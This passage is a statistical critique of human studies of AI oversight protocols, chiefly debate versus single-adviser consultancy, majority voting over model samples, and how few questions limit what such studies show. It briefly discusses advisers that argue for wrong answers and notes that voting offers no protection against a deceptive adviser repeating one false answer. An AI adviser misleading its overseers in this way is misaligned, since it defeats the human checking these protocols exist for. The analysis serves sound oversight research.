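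He also proves that discussion cannot add information about the answer when every agent has the same evidence, though it can still help agents use that evidence better. This limits what *Debate or Vote* implies for oversight, because in the experiments where only the advisers could read the story, debate gave the judge information that no vote among judges could supply. The right baseline in such a study is a vote among the advisers. That comparison fairly tests whether the protocol produces more right answers, but voting offers no protection against a deceptive adviser, which could give the same false answer in every sample.

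### Fifteen practitioners who agreed with each other

People also share errors. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, asked 15 practitioners, each with at least two years' experience running A/B tests, to predict the results of 50 tests. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and counts which produces more sales or sign-ups. The practitioners saw pictures of both versions. All 50 tests had statistically significant results, and the original version had won exactly half.

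Individually, they were right 48.5% of the time. Their majority answer was right on 24 of the 50 items (48%, with a 95% interval of about 35% to 61%), which is no better than guessing.

The practitioners did, however, agree with each other more often than people guessing independently would. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.53, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they chose both versions about equally often, any two of them agreed on about three-quarters of the items, compared with half for two independent guessers. They seem to have shared a theory of what makes a good web page, but the theory did not predict the results.

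A standard formula shows how little a panel like this adds to one person. If the answers of *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With *n* = 15 and ρ = 0.54, this gives 1.8. A panel of 16 votes from the AI model that Dooskin tested on the same kind of task was worth about two. But a low number alone does not mean that the judges are wrong, because 15 perfect judges would also agree on everything and count as one. Only the answer key could distinguish the practitioners from such a panel, and in real oversight there is no answer key.

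Dooskin works for a company that sells predictions of this kind and benefits from a finding that experts do no better than chance. Fifty items are also too few to rule out modest skill. Neither problem weakens the main lesson much, because the practitioners' strong agreement is hard to explain by chance and clearly did not make them accurate.

### Using agreement to decide what people check

Agreement can still be informative on tasks where a model is usually right. Wang and colleagues found that the larger the share of samples behind an answer, the more often it was correct. A simple rule for oversight would therefore be to ask the model the same question many times, accept an answer if most samples agree on it, and otherwise send the question to a person.

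Jain and colleagues used this rule when they left their fact-checker's least confident cases to human raters. The fact-checker gave up to 50 verdicts on each sentence, and the human raters decided the sentences where no more than 62% of the verdicts agreed with the majority. The fact-checker's majority verdicts were 87.7% accurate without human help, so the gain from adding people was an improvement on self-consistency.

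The gain from such a rule is

*s*(*h* − *m*),

where *s* is the share of items sent to people, *h* is their accuracy on those items, and *m* is the accuracy of the model's majority answer on the same items. In the unaided case, people received 14.6% of the sentences and were right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the model. The gain is 0.146 × 10.8, or 1.6 points.

A new protocol has to raise *h* above the score that the same number of unaided people would get by voting on the same items. The one-turn debate in this study did not do this. For a stricter test, researchers could add an arm that sends the uncertain items to a second model instead of to people. People may have an advantage here, since human and model errors correlated at 0.41 in the study by Shi and colleagues, while the two models' errors correlated at 0.60. Yet that study found no average gain from selecting answers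 by confidence, even though the signals tried included agreement among five samples.

Errors on which the samples agree also limit the gain. Based on the published figures, the fact-checker made about 236 errors, and people saw only about 111 of them. Even perfect raters would have left the other 125 in place, so overall accuracy could not have exceeded 93.5%.

Agreement among a model's answers can also become a weaker sign of correctness as models become more consistent. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found the highest agreement in GPT-4.1, the strongest model it tested, with 89% of samples on average giving the most common answer. But agreement was least related to correctness in that model, and its answers were no more accurate than those of a smaller version. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data, so it is only suggestive.

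Dooskin's AI panel failed in a similar way. In earlier data, its predictions had looked more accurate when the votes agreed. In a preregistered test on 109 other A/B tests, the panel was unanimous on 33 and right on 25 of those. Always choosing the new version of the page would have been right on 31 of them. The panel was also consistent, repeating its earlier prediction on all 31 unanimous cases for which a previous run had also made one. The test gave no evidence that agreement among the votes is a useful signal, but it was too small to rule that out.

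People who see several samples may rely on agreement among them without being told to. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), some participants who saw ten responses to the same question took consistency as a sign of accuracy. An interview participant in *RELIC* (2023) was inclined to trust the model if the first three samples agreed, though participants also found comparing samples difficult. If judges do well after seeing many answers from a model, researchers should therefore check whether a program that only counts those answers would have done as well.

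## A debate study with 507 human participants

In a 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate between two AI advisers (p = .028). Among people who heard from a single adviser, a setup called assigned consultancy, it went from 51.25% to 48.75%. The paper reports no test comparing the two human arms, so it doesn't establish that debate works better than consultancy, although that may well be true. The people in the debate arm also started well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

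### One debate per person

The researchers wrote 100 questions, ten on each of ten scientific and technological developments, such as quantum computers and images of black holes. Each development has a true and a false general claim. For supersonic aircraft, the true claim is that people have built them, and the false one is that nobody has built one that flies reliably. Each question offers two specific statements, one following from each claim. For example, the statements in a question about US policy in the 1970s are that the government banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market, and that it funded exploratory research and gave up.

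Participants first chose between the two general claims. The researchers wanted about as many people with the wrong general belief as with the right one, so where the numbers were uneven, they randomly removed people from the larger group. Participants then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence. Those in the debate arms read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, and answered again.

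The paper's appendix gives the size of each arm and the share of people who changed their answer in each direction, which is enough to recover the counts:

| Arm | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 | 39 | 16 | 18 |
| Debate | 92 | 38 | 53 | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 45 | 52 | – | – |
| Debate, before a discussion among people | 127 | 66 | 80 | 21 | 7 |
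| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 53 | 57 | 18 | 14 |

The arms add up to 493 people, slightly fewer than the 507 in the paper's headline.

This design improves on earlier debate studies in several ways. Each person judged a single debate, so nobody could learn the advisers' habits or carry an impression from one debate to the next. Recording people's first answers separates what they learned from what they already believed, and shows whether they abandon right answers as well as wrong ones after a debate. The researchers also applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which raises p-values to account for the number of tests a study runs. In the debate arm, 19 people changed to the right answer and 4 to the wrong one. An uncorrected exact test of that difference gives a p-value of about .003, which the correction raised to .028. The data and code are public.

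Comparisons between the arms are less well supported. The paper describes random assignment of people to questions but not to arms, and it mentions no preregistration. Average pay was £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate. Judges in the consultancy arm could ask questions in a live exchange, while those in the debate arm read a finished transcript. The researchers excluded more than a quarter of the about 690 people recruited, partly because of an attention check that came after the debate or consultancy. If one format was harder to follow, that check could have removed different kinds of people from each arm.

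### A significant gain in only one arm

Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, explain why separate before-and-after tests cannot show that two treatments differ. In one of their examples, a trial of an anti-ageing cream, wrinkles improved significantly in the group that used the cream (p = .013) but not in the placebo group (p = .11). The media reported that the cream had been proven to work, but the difference between the groups was not significant.

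Suppose two treatments are equally good, and each arm has a probability *P* of detecting its own improvement. The probability that exactly one arm shows a significant improvement is

2*P*(1 − *P*).

When *P* is one half, 50% of such trials would appear to favour one treatment over the other, compared with the 5% that a valid test allows.

Three arms of the debate experiment received the same treatment up to the second answer, because the two discussion arms also began with a debate on the question. Accuracy rose by 16 points in the first of these arms, 11 in the second and 4 in the third. Only the first gain was significant after correction. If a significant gain in one arm and a nonsignificant gain in another were enough to show that debate works better than consultancy, they would also show that debate works better than the identical debate in the other two arms.

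*Interaction effect*, a guide to this error, recommends testing whether the change differs between groups. For debate and consultancy, the answer depends on how one allows for their different starting points:

| What is compared | Debate's advantage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 8.9 points | −6 to +24 |
| Change in accuracy | 18.8 points | +2 to +36 |
| Final accuracy of people with the same first answer | 12.2 points | −1 to +26 |

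The first two estimates differ by the 10 points that separated the arms at the start. In *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, Clifton and Clifton (2019) explain that when one group starts low by chance, comparing changes overstates the benefit of its treatment, because some of the rise would have happened anyway. Some of the initial gap also remains at the end, so comparing final scores understates the benefit. They recommend adjusting for the starting score.

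Their derivation covers continuous scores, but right and wrong answers have a simple equivalent. The last row of the table compares the two arms separately for people whose first answers were right and people whose first answers were wrong, then averages the two differences, weighted by group size. The resulting 12-point advantage for debate would matter in practice if it were real. The interval just includes zero, so the data favour debate but are not conclusive.

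For people judging alone, the paper's only direct test between arms compares the debate arm with the arm that answered a related question. For AI judges, the researchers did test debate directly against consultancy and found no significant difference.

### Fewer right answers lost

The recorded first answers also show that debate's advantage came from more people keeping a right answer. Among people who started with a right answer, 34 of 38 kept it in the debate arm (89%), compared with 23 of 41 in the consultancy arm (56%). Debate was no better at correcting mistakes. Among people who started with a wrong answer, 19 of 54 corrected it in the debate arm (35%), compared with 16 of 39 in the consultancy arm (41%).

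This pattern comes from an unplanned comparison, but the closest earlier study found something similar. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 people each judged claims about COVID-19 in several sessions. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. In a direct test, debate had a 10-point advantage over consultancy (p < .01). Among judges with mainstream views on the pandemic, wrong answers became right in about 15.5% of sessions under both protocols, but right answers became wrong in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates.

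People find it hard to resist an assigned adviser, who defends the wrong answer half the time. In the COVID-19 study, judges who started with the right answer and met an adviser arguing against it kept their answer in only 49% of 140 sessions. A judge who always adopted the adviser's answer would change half of all answers, losing right ones and correcting wrong ones at the same rate. Judges in the consultancy arm of Carro and colleagues' study came close to this, changing 43% of their answers at nearly equal rates in both directions. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, more than with debate, where it rose from 58 to 68.

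Debate therefore seems to have helped people in these studies mostly by protecting them from a misleading adviser, rather than by helping them see their own mistakes.

### Starting below 50%

On a question with two options, a group that starts below 50% will tend to improve even if it learns nothing. Suppose a group's initial accuracy is *a*, and a share *r* of its members forget their first answer and guess again. Its expected accuracy is then

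*a* + *r*(0.5 − *a*).

If everyone in the debate arm had guessed again at random, accuracy would have risen from 41.3% to 50%. That rise of 8.7 points is more than half of the observed gain. This is a form of regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by one closer to the average.

The debate arm's low starting accuracy seems partly due to chance. The other four arms started between 50% and 52%. The gap was widest among people with the wrong general belief, who answered 20% of the specific questions correctly in the debate arm and about 33% in the other arms. These people also accounted for 11 of the 15 correct answers the debate arm gained on net.

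The debate arm ended with 53 right answers out of 92, and the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%. An exact test against 50% gives a p-value of about .18, so the final score alone doesn't show that people who had read a debate did better than chance.

That check ignores people's first answers, which make guessing a poor explanation of the whole gain. People who were guessing again would change right and wrong answers equally often, but participants changed 11% of their right answers and 35% of their wrong ones (p ≈ .01). Someone who guesses again has an even chance of repeating the first answer, so if guessing caused every change, the 25% of answers that changed would mean that half the group guessed. The formula then predicts a rise of 4.3 points, about a quarter of the actual 16.3.

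Adding the other two groups who read the same kind of debate strengthens the evidence considerably. Of these 324 people, 157 were right before the debate (48.5%) and 190 after it (58.6%). The interval for the final score is about 53% to 64%, and the test against 50% gives p ≈ .002. Nobody planned this pooled analysis in advance, and the interval treats the 324 people as independent although many of them judged the same questions. Still, the pooled group started close to 50%, so regression to chance can explain very little of the gain. The 10-point gain is probably a better estimate of the effect of reading a debate than the published 16 points.

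Pooling adds much less precision to the comparison with consultancy. The debate readers' final accuracy was 9.9 points higher, with an interval of −2 to +22. Most of that uncertainty comes from having only 80 people in the consultancy arm, so more debate readers would barely reduce it.

The average gain also depends on whom the researchers recruited. In the debate arm, people with the wrong general belief improved by 24 points and people with the right one by 9. If four-fifths of the participants had held the right belief, the same changes would have produced an average gain of about 12 points instead of 16. A balanced sample works well for studying changes in both directions, but readers need the two results separately to estimate what debate would do for an ordinary group.

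### Answering twice without a debate

People also change their answers for reasons other than guessing, such as noticing a word they had overlooked or remembering a relevant fact. In *Beyond the Bubble* (Hardy, Kostal and colleagues, 2026), 105 students answered eight geology questions and later saw the questions again with their original answers. Some had to explain their choice the second time, which made no detectable difference. The students changed 5.5% of their answers. Changes from wrong to right made up 2.7% of all answers and changes from right to wrong 1.0%, for an average gain of 1.8 points.

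People taking a US medical licensing exam gained even less from changing their answers. *Investigation of answer changes on the USMLE Step 2 Clinical Knowledge examination* reports that in one block of about 44 questions, examinees made an average of 0.59 changes from wrong to right and 0.40 from right to wrong. Their scores rose by about 0.4 percentage points.

These figures suggest that a second answer alone would not have produced a 10-point gain, let alone a 16-point one. But both groups had studied their subject, while the participants in the debate experiment knew little about theirs. Hardy and colleagues found that students were more likely to change answers they had been less sure of, so people who are mostly guessing may change their answers more often.

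A control arm would measure this directly. Its participants would answer the question, read an equally long debate about something unrelated, and answer again. If their accuracy rose from 41% to 45%, about 12 of the 16 points gained in the debate arm would be due to the debate, but if it rose to 50%, only about 7 would be. The control arm would also account for other effects of taking part, such as participants suspecting that their first answer was wrong because they were asked twice.

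Recording a prior may influence the result, because people who have committed to an answer may defend it. *Promoting coping competence for psychological stressors in nursing training* describes a Solomon four-group design, which can detect this effect. Two groups receive the treatment and two do not, and only one group in each pair answers the questions beforehand. If debate readers do equally well with and without the first question, recording the prior is probably harmless. The extra arms are expensive, though, so the control arm with two answers should come first.

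### Questions the debate did not cover

In one arm, the researchers asked participants a different question on the same topic after the debate. For example, someone who had read about US policy on supersonic flight might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a failed test flight. Participants in this arm answered 58.4% of the second questions correctly, compared with 57.6% in the arm that answered the original question again. Carro and colleagues take the similarity as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions.

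The interval for the difference between the arms runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points. The data are therefore compatible with people doing 15 points better on the related question than on the debated one, but also with their doing 13 points worse, which would cancel most of the 16-point gain. This does not show that the arms are equivalent. To show that, the researchers would have had to choose a margin in advance, such as 5 points, and collect enough data for the whole interval to fall inside it.

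The related-question arm also provides little evidence of a benefit on its own. The paper's interval for its accuracy is 49% to 67%, and an uncorrected exact test against 50% gives p ≈ .14. The ordinary debate arm's accuracy did not differ significantly from 50% either, so the similarity of the two final scores is weak evidence about transfer. A better comparison would be with people who answer the related question without having read a debate on the topic.

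Some transfer is still likely, because the researchers built the questions so that each adviser had to argue consistently from its general claim. In the supersonic debate, one adviser pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. The other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A reader who learns that Concorde carried passengers can work out the answer about the accident without becoming a better judge more broadly.

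In all ten topics, the true general claim is that scientists have achieved something or are making progress towards it, and the false claim is that they have not. Since the specific statements follow the general claims, a participant could ignore the arguments and always choose the statement that assumes the achievement is real. This rule is a null baseline with a score near 100%, and it gives the right answer on all ten example questions in the paper's appendix.

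Participants saw one debate and received no feedback, so they are very unlikely to have learned the rule during the study. Their improvement is still hard to interpret, because an adviser defending a real achievement can cite names, dates and records, and readers may find such details convincing whether or not they are true. If so, debate would raise accuracy on these questions and lower it on questions where the claimed achievement never happened. Adding questions of the second kind would show whether debate helps participants judge what is true or only makes them more willing to believe that a claimed achievement is real.

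### Voting and discussion

The largest gains in the paper come from voting. The researchers put 216 of the people who had read a debate into 72 groups of three, with everyone in a group having read the same debate. The majority answer was right in 31 groups (43.1%) before the debate and 45 (62.5%) after it. With votes weighted by confidence, the group answer was right in 33 groups (45.8%) before and 47 (65.3%) after. Both gains had a corrected p-value of .028.

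These results come largely from the same answers as the earlier ones, so they are not independent confirmation that debate helps. The researchers formed the groups after collecting the data, and the members never met. Individual members gained 13 points on average. When accuracy is near 50%, a vote of three independent judges increases any change by about half, so the 13 points become the 19.4-point gain the paper reports. The final accuracy of 62.5% is a better measure of what voting offers, and it is only about 4 points above the 58.6% accuracy of all debate readers. Weighting votes by confidence made two more of the 72 groups correct.

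Discussion did not detectably improve accuracy. In one arm, two to four people talked online for three to ten minutes while a researcher posted neutral prompts. Of the 127 participants, 80 were right before the discussion and 79 were right afterwards. The interval for the change is about −6 to +5 points, ignoring the influence that people in the same discussion have on each other, so a large benefit is unlikely. In the other arm, each person talked with two AI models that argued for opposite answers, and the number of right answers went from 57 to 60 out of 105. Average confidence rose by about 5 points in both arms.

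Among AI judges, the effect of discussion depended on who took part. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to reach a consensus fell from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = .022). Panels of seven judges drawn from several models, with different assigned personalities, rose from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006). The experiment cannot show whether diversity would help people in the same way, because the human groups were small and made up of strangers, and it did not vary how much their views differed.

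### People and AI judges

Debate had mixed effects on AI models' accuracy, although the paper's title contrasts people, who correct their judgments through debate, with weaker models, which do not. When the researchers gave the models no instructions about what to believe, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% (p = .044) and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = .068). The accuracy of three other commercial models barely changed.

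Such high starting scores leave little room for improvement, so the researchers also told the models to hold either the right or the wrong general belief, which brought average accuracy close to 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% (p < .001) and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9% (p = .022). Gemini's gain is about the same as the 10-point gain for all human debate readers. An instructed belief is a poor substitute for one that a person holds, but these results don't support a general difference in how people and models respond to debate.

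Three small open models did worse, partly because they favoured whichever argument came first. Without an instructed belief, Gemma-3-4B was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second. The researchers noticed this because they showed every debate in both orders, which human studies also need to do.

The models' initial scores matter most for deciding whether the human protocols are useful. Before reading any debate, the five commercial models answered 85% to 93% of the questions correctly. The best human protocol reached 65.3%, so a person would have done far better by asking any of the five models and accepting its answer. The paper does not give the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5, the model that wrote the debates.

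## Why the number of questions matters

A study's result depends on which questions the researchers chose as well as on who answered them. Recruiting more people reduces only the uncertainty from the choice of people. When a study has few questions, the uncertainty from the choice of questions can be much larger, and the most common statistical tests leave it out.

In an experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers researched GPT-4's answers online. The experiment produced 5,088 final answers, but they all concern the same 48 questions, 12 in each of four fields. GPT-4 was wrong on three questions in each field, so all the experiment's findings about how people handle wrong answers come from 12 questions.

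### Questions differed more than people

Recchia and colleagues analysed the experiment partly with a mixed-effects model, a method that Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, explain for data in which many people respond to the same items. In its simplest form, the response of person *p* to question *i* is

*y* = *μ* + *β* × arm + *u*ₚ + *v*ᵢ + *e*.

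Here *μ* is the overall average, and *β* is the effect of the protocol, which applies only to people in the protocol's arm. *u*ₚ is how far this person is above or below average, *v*ᵢ is how much easier or harder this question is than average, and *e* is everything else. Treating *u* and *v* as random effects means assuming that the people and the questions are samples from larger populations, and estimating how much each population varies.

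The response variable in this experiment was the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability a person gave to the correct answer. On this scale, 50% is 0, 73% is 1 and 88% is 2. The standard deviation was 0.85 between questions and 0.29 between people.

Suppose an average person assigns 77% probability to the correct answer on an average question, which is about where the participants finished. The same person would assign 59% on a question one standard deviation harder and 89% on one that much easier. On the average question, someone one standard deviation below average would assign 71% to the correct answer, and someone one standard deviation above would assign 82%. The variance between questions was almost nine times the variance between people.

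Some of this variation comes from GPT-4 rather than the questions themselves. The statistical model had no term for whether GPT-4 was right, and people gave the correct answer a lower probability when GPT-4 had argued against it. An average gap of 2 on the log-odds scale between the questions GPT-4 got right and those it got wrong would by itself produce a standard deviation of 0.85.

Differences in difficulty do not distort a comparison in which both arms answer the same questions, because a hard question lowers both scores. A problem arises if the protocol helps on some questions and not on others. To allow for this, a mixed model needs a random slope for questions, which replaces *β* with *β* + *s*ᵢ, where *s*ᵢ is how much more or less than average the protocol helps on question *i*. Recchia and colleagues fitted a model with only random intercepts, the terms *u* and *v*.

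Leaving out slopes can make a result look much more certain than it is. The sign of slight harm from GPT-4's research guidelines came from the mixed model, in which the guided group's confidence in the correct answers grew by 0.16 less than the control group's on the log-odds scale (p = .010). The main planned test averaged the same gains over each person's 48 questions and found nearly the same difference, 0.17, but with a p-value of .09. Its standard error, calculated from the published standard deviations, is about 0.094, compared with 0.060 in the mixed model.

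This is probably because some people gained more confidence than others on most questions. The mixed model had no slope for people, so it counted one person's 48 gains as independent evidence. As a result, p = .010 overstates the evidence that the guidelines did harm. Neither analysis allows for guidelines that help on some questions and hurt on others.

### People who rely on the same answers

Accuracy varied remarkably little between people who had seen GPT-4's answers. The standard deviation was 4 percentage points in the control group and 6 in the group with guidelines. If everyone had an independent 74% chance of being right on each of the 48 questions, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of

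√(0.74 × 0.26 / 48) = 6.3 points.

The observed scores leave no room for differences in skill, and those in the control group are closer together than luck would put them.

Shared reliance on GPT-4 can explain this, even if nobody accepts all of its answers. Suppose that each person keeps 90% of its right answers and corrects 26% of its wrong ones, independently of everyone else. The average is then 74%, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points. In general, if people are equally skilled and *V* is the variance in accuracy between questions, the variance between people's scores on *I* questions is

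(*m*(1 − *m*) − *V*) / *I*,

where *m* is the average accuracy. The more the questions differ, the more alike people's scores become.

A test across people measures uncertainty from the spread of their scores. With a standard deviation of 4 points and about 53 people, the 95% interval for the control group's accuracy is about ±1 point. That interval is a good guide to how another 53 freelancers would do on the same 48 questions, but it is of little use for predicting how they would do on new ones. If a thousand people accepted every GPT-4 answer, their scores would be identical and the interval would have zero width, but those scores would provide no more information than GPT-4's own score on the 48 questions. If the researchers had drawn those questions at random, the 95% interval for GPT-4's accuracy would be about ±12 points.

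### Are the questions a sample?

Psychologists have argued about this since Clark's *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973) criticised researchers for drawing conclusions about language in general from studies of a few dozen words. The researchers had tested whether their results would hold for new people, but not for new words. Clark reanalysed a 1970 experiment on how quickly people recognise words with several meanings. The effect of having several meanings disappeared once the analysis treated both the people and the words as samples.

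Clark's remedy combined two tests, one across people (with the statistic *F*₁) and one across items (*F*₂):

min*F*′ = *F*₁*F*₂ / (*F*₁ + *F*₂).

If both statistics are 6 in a study with 50 or so people and items, each test is significant, with a p-value of about .02, but min*F*′ is only 3, with a p-value of about .09. A result can therefore pass both tests without good evidence that it holds for new people and new items at once. Forster and Dickinson (1976) simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that in extreme cases the separate tests produced false positives at least ten times as often as they should. They also found that min*F*′ is too cautious when items vary little.

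In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) extended the argument to experiments that use stimuli such as photographs of faces to represent a social group. They showed that ignoring variation among either people or stimuli causes substantial bias, and recommended mixed models with random effects for both.

The problem is worst when each arm gets different questions, because differences in difficulty no longer cancel. The 2022 chatbot study by Bowman and colleagues had this weakness, with 100 questions in each condition. If accuracy varied between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, chance differences in difficulty between the two sets would add about ±8 points of uncertainty to the difference in accuracy. The average gains of 18 and 28 points are too large for that to explain.

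Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, defended the simpler test across people for many experiments. Clark's bias arises when the items in one condition happen to differ from those in another. Matching the items closely, or using every item equally often in each condition, removes most of that bias. Treating items as fixed is also correct when they are all the items of interest, as when a hospital wants to know whether a protocol improves decisions on a fixed list of 48 procedures.

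Matching accounts for differences in difficulty between questions, but not for differences in the protocol's effect from one question to another. Raaijmakers's *A further look at the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (2003) discusses counterbalanced experiments where only some items show the effect. Suppose a protocol raises accuracy by 60 points on 4 of 48 questions and does nothing on the rest. The average gain is 5 points, and a test across enough people will detect it every time, since everyone improves on the same four questions. The result is true of those 48 questions, but another 48 might include one such question or eight, which would make the average gain about 1 point or 10 points.

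A different objection is that researchers rarely choose their questions at random. The statistics blog Data Colada criticises papers on this topic for assuming that any set of stimuli is representative, and for recommending dozens or hundreds of stimuli with little attention to how to choose them. For finding out why an effect occurs, a few carefully chosen stimuli may be more useful than a large, careless sample.

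Adding questions to an oversight study does not fix a flaw that all the questions share. In the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues, the true claim was always the optimistic one, and a thousand more questions like that would have given a more precise answer with the same flaw. Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, argue for variety because, with too few stimuli, researchers may not know whether they have tested their hypothesis or some peculiarity of the stimuli.

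Whether to treat questions as fixed therefore depends on the claim. A test across people is enough to conclude that the guidelines did not help on these 48 questions. But concluding that guidelines like these do not help people check AI answers in law also requires a test across questions, because the claim covers questions outside the study. Most oversight studies are of interest because of broader claims like this one.

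### The error floor

Let *t* be the standard deviation of a protocol's true effect between questions. If researchers sample *I* questions, the average effect on those questions will differ from the average over all such questions, with a standard error of

*t* / √*I*.

The number of people does not appear in this formula. More people make the estimate for the chosen questions more precise, but the total standard error cannot fall below this floor. A test at the 5% level has 80% power to detect an effect of about 2.8 standard errors. Even with unlimited people, the smallest effects a study could reliably detect are therefore:

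| Questions | *t* = 5 points | *t* = 15 points | *t* = 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 points | 12 points | 24 points |
| 48 | 2 points | 6 points | 12 points |
| 192 | 1 point | 3 points | 6 points |

Real studies have a limited number of people, so they will do worse than this. Halving the floor takes four times as many questions.

The value of *t* matters a great deal, but the main human studies of debate and AI assistance do not report it. If the average gain is 5 points, *t* is 15, and the effects follow a bell curve, the protocol lowers accuracy on 37% of questions. The invented protocol that helped on only 4 of 48 questions has an even larger *t*, about 17.

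Published results also suggest that *t* can be large. In the study by Shi and colleagues, raters with Gemini's subtasks kept its right answers 11 percentage points more often than unaided raters, but corrected its errors 14 points less often. This difference implies a *t* of about 12 points, even if the effect didn't vary among the questions Gemini got right or among those it got wrong.

Researchers can remove this part of the variation by fixing the share of questions the model gets wrong, as Recchia and colleagues did. Then only differences among the right answers and among the wrong answers add to the floor for overall accuracy. But the precision of the separate result for wrong answers still depends on how many there are. Recchia and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups on the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong. If *t* among those questions was 15 points, the experiment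 could easily have missed a 10-point effect.

The floor also changes what their overall comparison shows. The standard error of the difference in accuracy between the two groups is about 1 point, based on the spread between people. With a *t* of 15 points and 48 questions, the choice of questions adds a standard error of about 2.2 points. If guidelines like these made no difference on average across all such questions, a test across people would still find a significant effect about 40% of the time, instead of 5%.

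With both sources of uncertainty included, the 95% interval for the guidelines' effect is about −6 to +4 points, instead of about −3 to +1. The wider interval still excludes the 8-point improvement that the researchers designed the study to detect, so their main conclusion also holds for new questions, unless the effect varied across questions far more than this interval allows for.

### The same questions for everyone, or a large pool

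Recchia and colleagues gave everyone in the research experiment the same 48 questions, 12 of which GPT-4 got wrong. In their earlier chatbot experiment, 192 people each answered four questions from a pool of 192, so about four people saw each question. GPT-3.5 got 48 of the questions in that pool wrong, four times as many.

These are rough estimates of what such designs can detect with 80% power. They assume that half of the people are in each arm, that both arms answer every question equally often, that average accuracy is about 74%, that people's skill varies by 5 points, and that *t* is 15 points:

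| Design | Total answers | Answers per question | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 106 people answer the same 48 questions | 5,088 | 106 | 7.5 points |
| 1,060 people answer the same 48 questions | 50,880 | 1,060 | 6.2 points |
| 106 people answer 48 each from a pool of 480 | 5,088 | about 11 | 4.8 points |
| 192 people answer 4 each from a pool of 192 | 768 | 4 | 9.5 points |

Using ten times as many questions would improve the first design more than recruiting ten times as many people, without any extra work for the judges. The last design has a low floor but collects too few answers to get near it.

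In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) found the same pattern when people rated computer-written summaries of news articles. For a fixed number of ratings, giving each person different articles always gave more power to tell the systems apart than having several people rate the same ones. Their raters compared all the systems on each article. Oversight studies usually cannot do this, because someone who has read a debate about a question cannot then judge it afresh with a single adviser. Researchers can instead assign each question to one arm for some people and the other arm for others.

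A large pool of questions takes more work to build. For the research experiment, experts reviewed every reworded law and surgery question to make sure it still had a clear answer. One expert wrote the Lojban questions and another validated them. Preparing 480 questions this way would take ten times the work. If questions are hard to produce and judges are easy to recruit, a medium-sized pool is sensible, such as 150 questions with about 34 answers each. Under the same assumptions, that design could detect an effect of about 5.6 points.

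### Questions that share a topic

Questions on the same topic provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. The 100 questions in the experiment by Carro and colleagues covered only ten topics. If the effects of debate on two questions from the same topic correlate at 0.3, the 100 questions provide about as much information as 27 unrelated ones. Studies that ask several questions about one story have the same problem.

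Topics add their own floor. If the average effect varies between topics with a standard deviation of *w*, and the study samples *K* topics, the standard error cannot fall below

√(*w*²/*K* + *t*²/*I*),

where *t* now covers only differences between questions within a topic. With four fields and a *w* of just 5 points, a study could not reliably detect effects smaller than 7 points, even with thousands of questions in each field. With 48 questions and a *t* of 15 points, the limit rises to about 9.

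There is some reason to expect such differences in the research experiment. For questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that 10 of the 18 surgery guidelines would steer a non-expert in a helpful direction, but only 4 of the 18 Lojban guidelines would. If these judgments reflect how useful the guidelines were to participants, the guidelines would have helped more in surgery than in Lojban.

The mixed model included a random effect for topic but estimated its variance as zero, which statisticians call a singular fit. Four topics are far too few to estimate how much topics differ, so the zero estimate is not evidence that they are alike. With so few topics, it is usually better to report the effect for each one and limit the conclusion to those topics.

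### When the model does not fit

In the chatbot experiment, Recchia and colleagues planned four mixed models with random effects for people and questions. One had a singular fit, and another failed to converge, meaning the software could not find a best set of estimates. Such problems are unsurprising with only about four answers per person and four per question, each recorded before and after the conversation.

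The researchers therefore also reported simpler models without random effects. Where the model with random effects converged, the two versions gave similar results. For example, the test of whether people moved less towards GPT-3.5's answer when that answer was wrong gave p = .02 without random effects and p = .03 with them. But the random-effects model for accuracy failed to converge, so the published test of whether opposing arguments improved accuracy treats all 1,536 answers as independent.

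Treating related answers as independent can greatly increase the false positive rate. Steen and Markert simulated ratings of systems that were equally good overall, with three people rating every summary. Standard tests gave a significant result about 40% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Even with 60 people, the false positive rate was about 3 percentage points too high.

For their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues preregistered when they would switch to a simpler model. The order of simplification matters because removing the slope for questions is often the easiest way to make a model converge, but it also removes the error floor from the results. If both arms answer the same questions equally often, researchers can more safely drop background variables such as education first.

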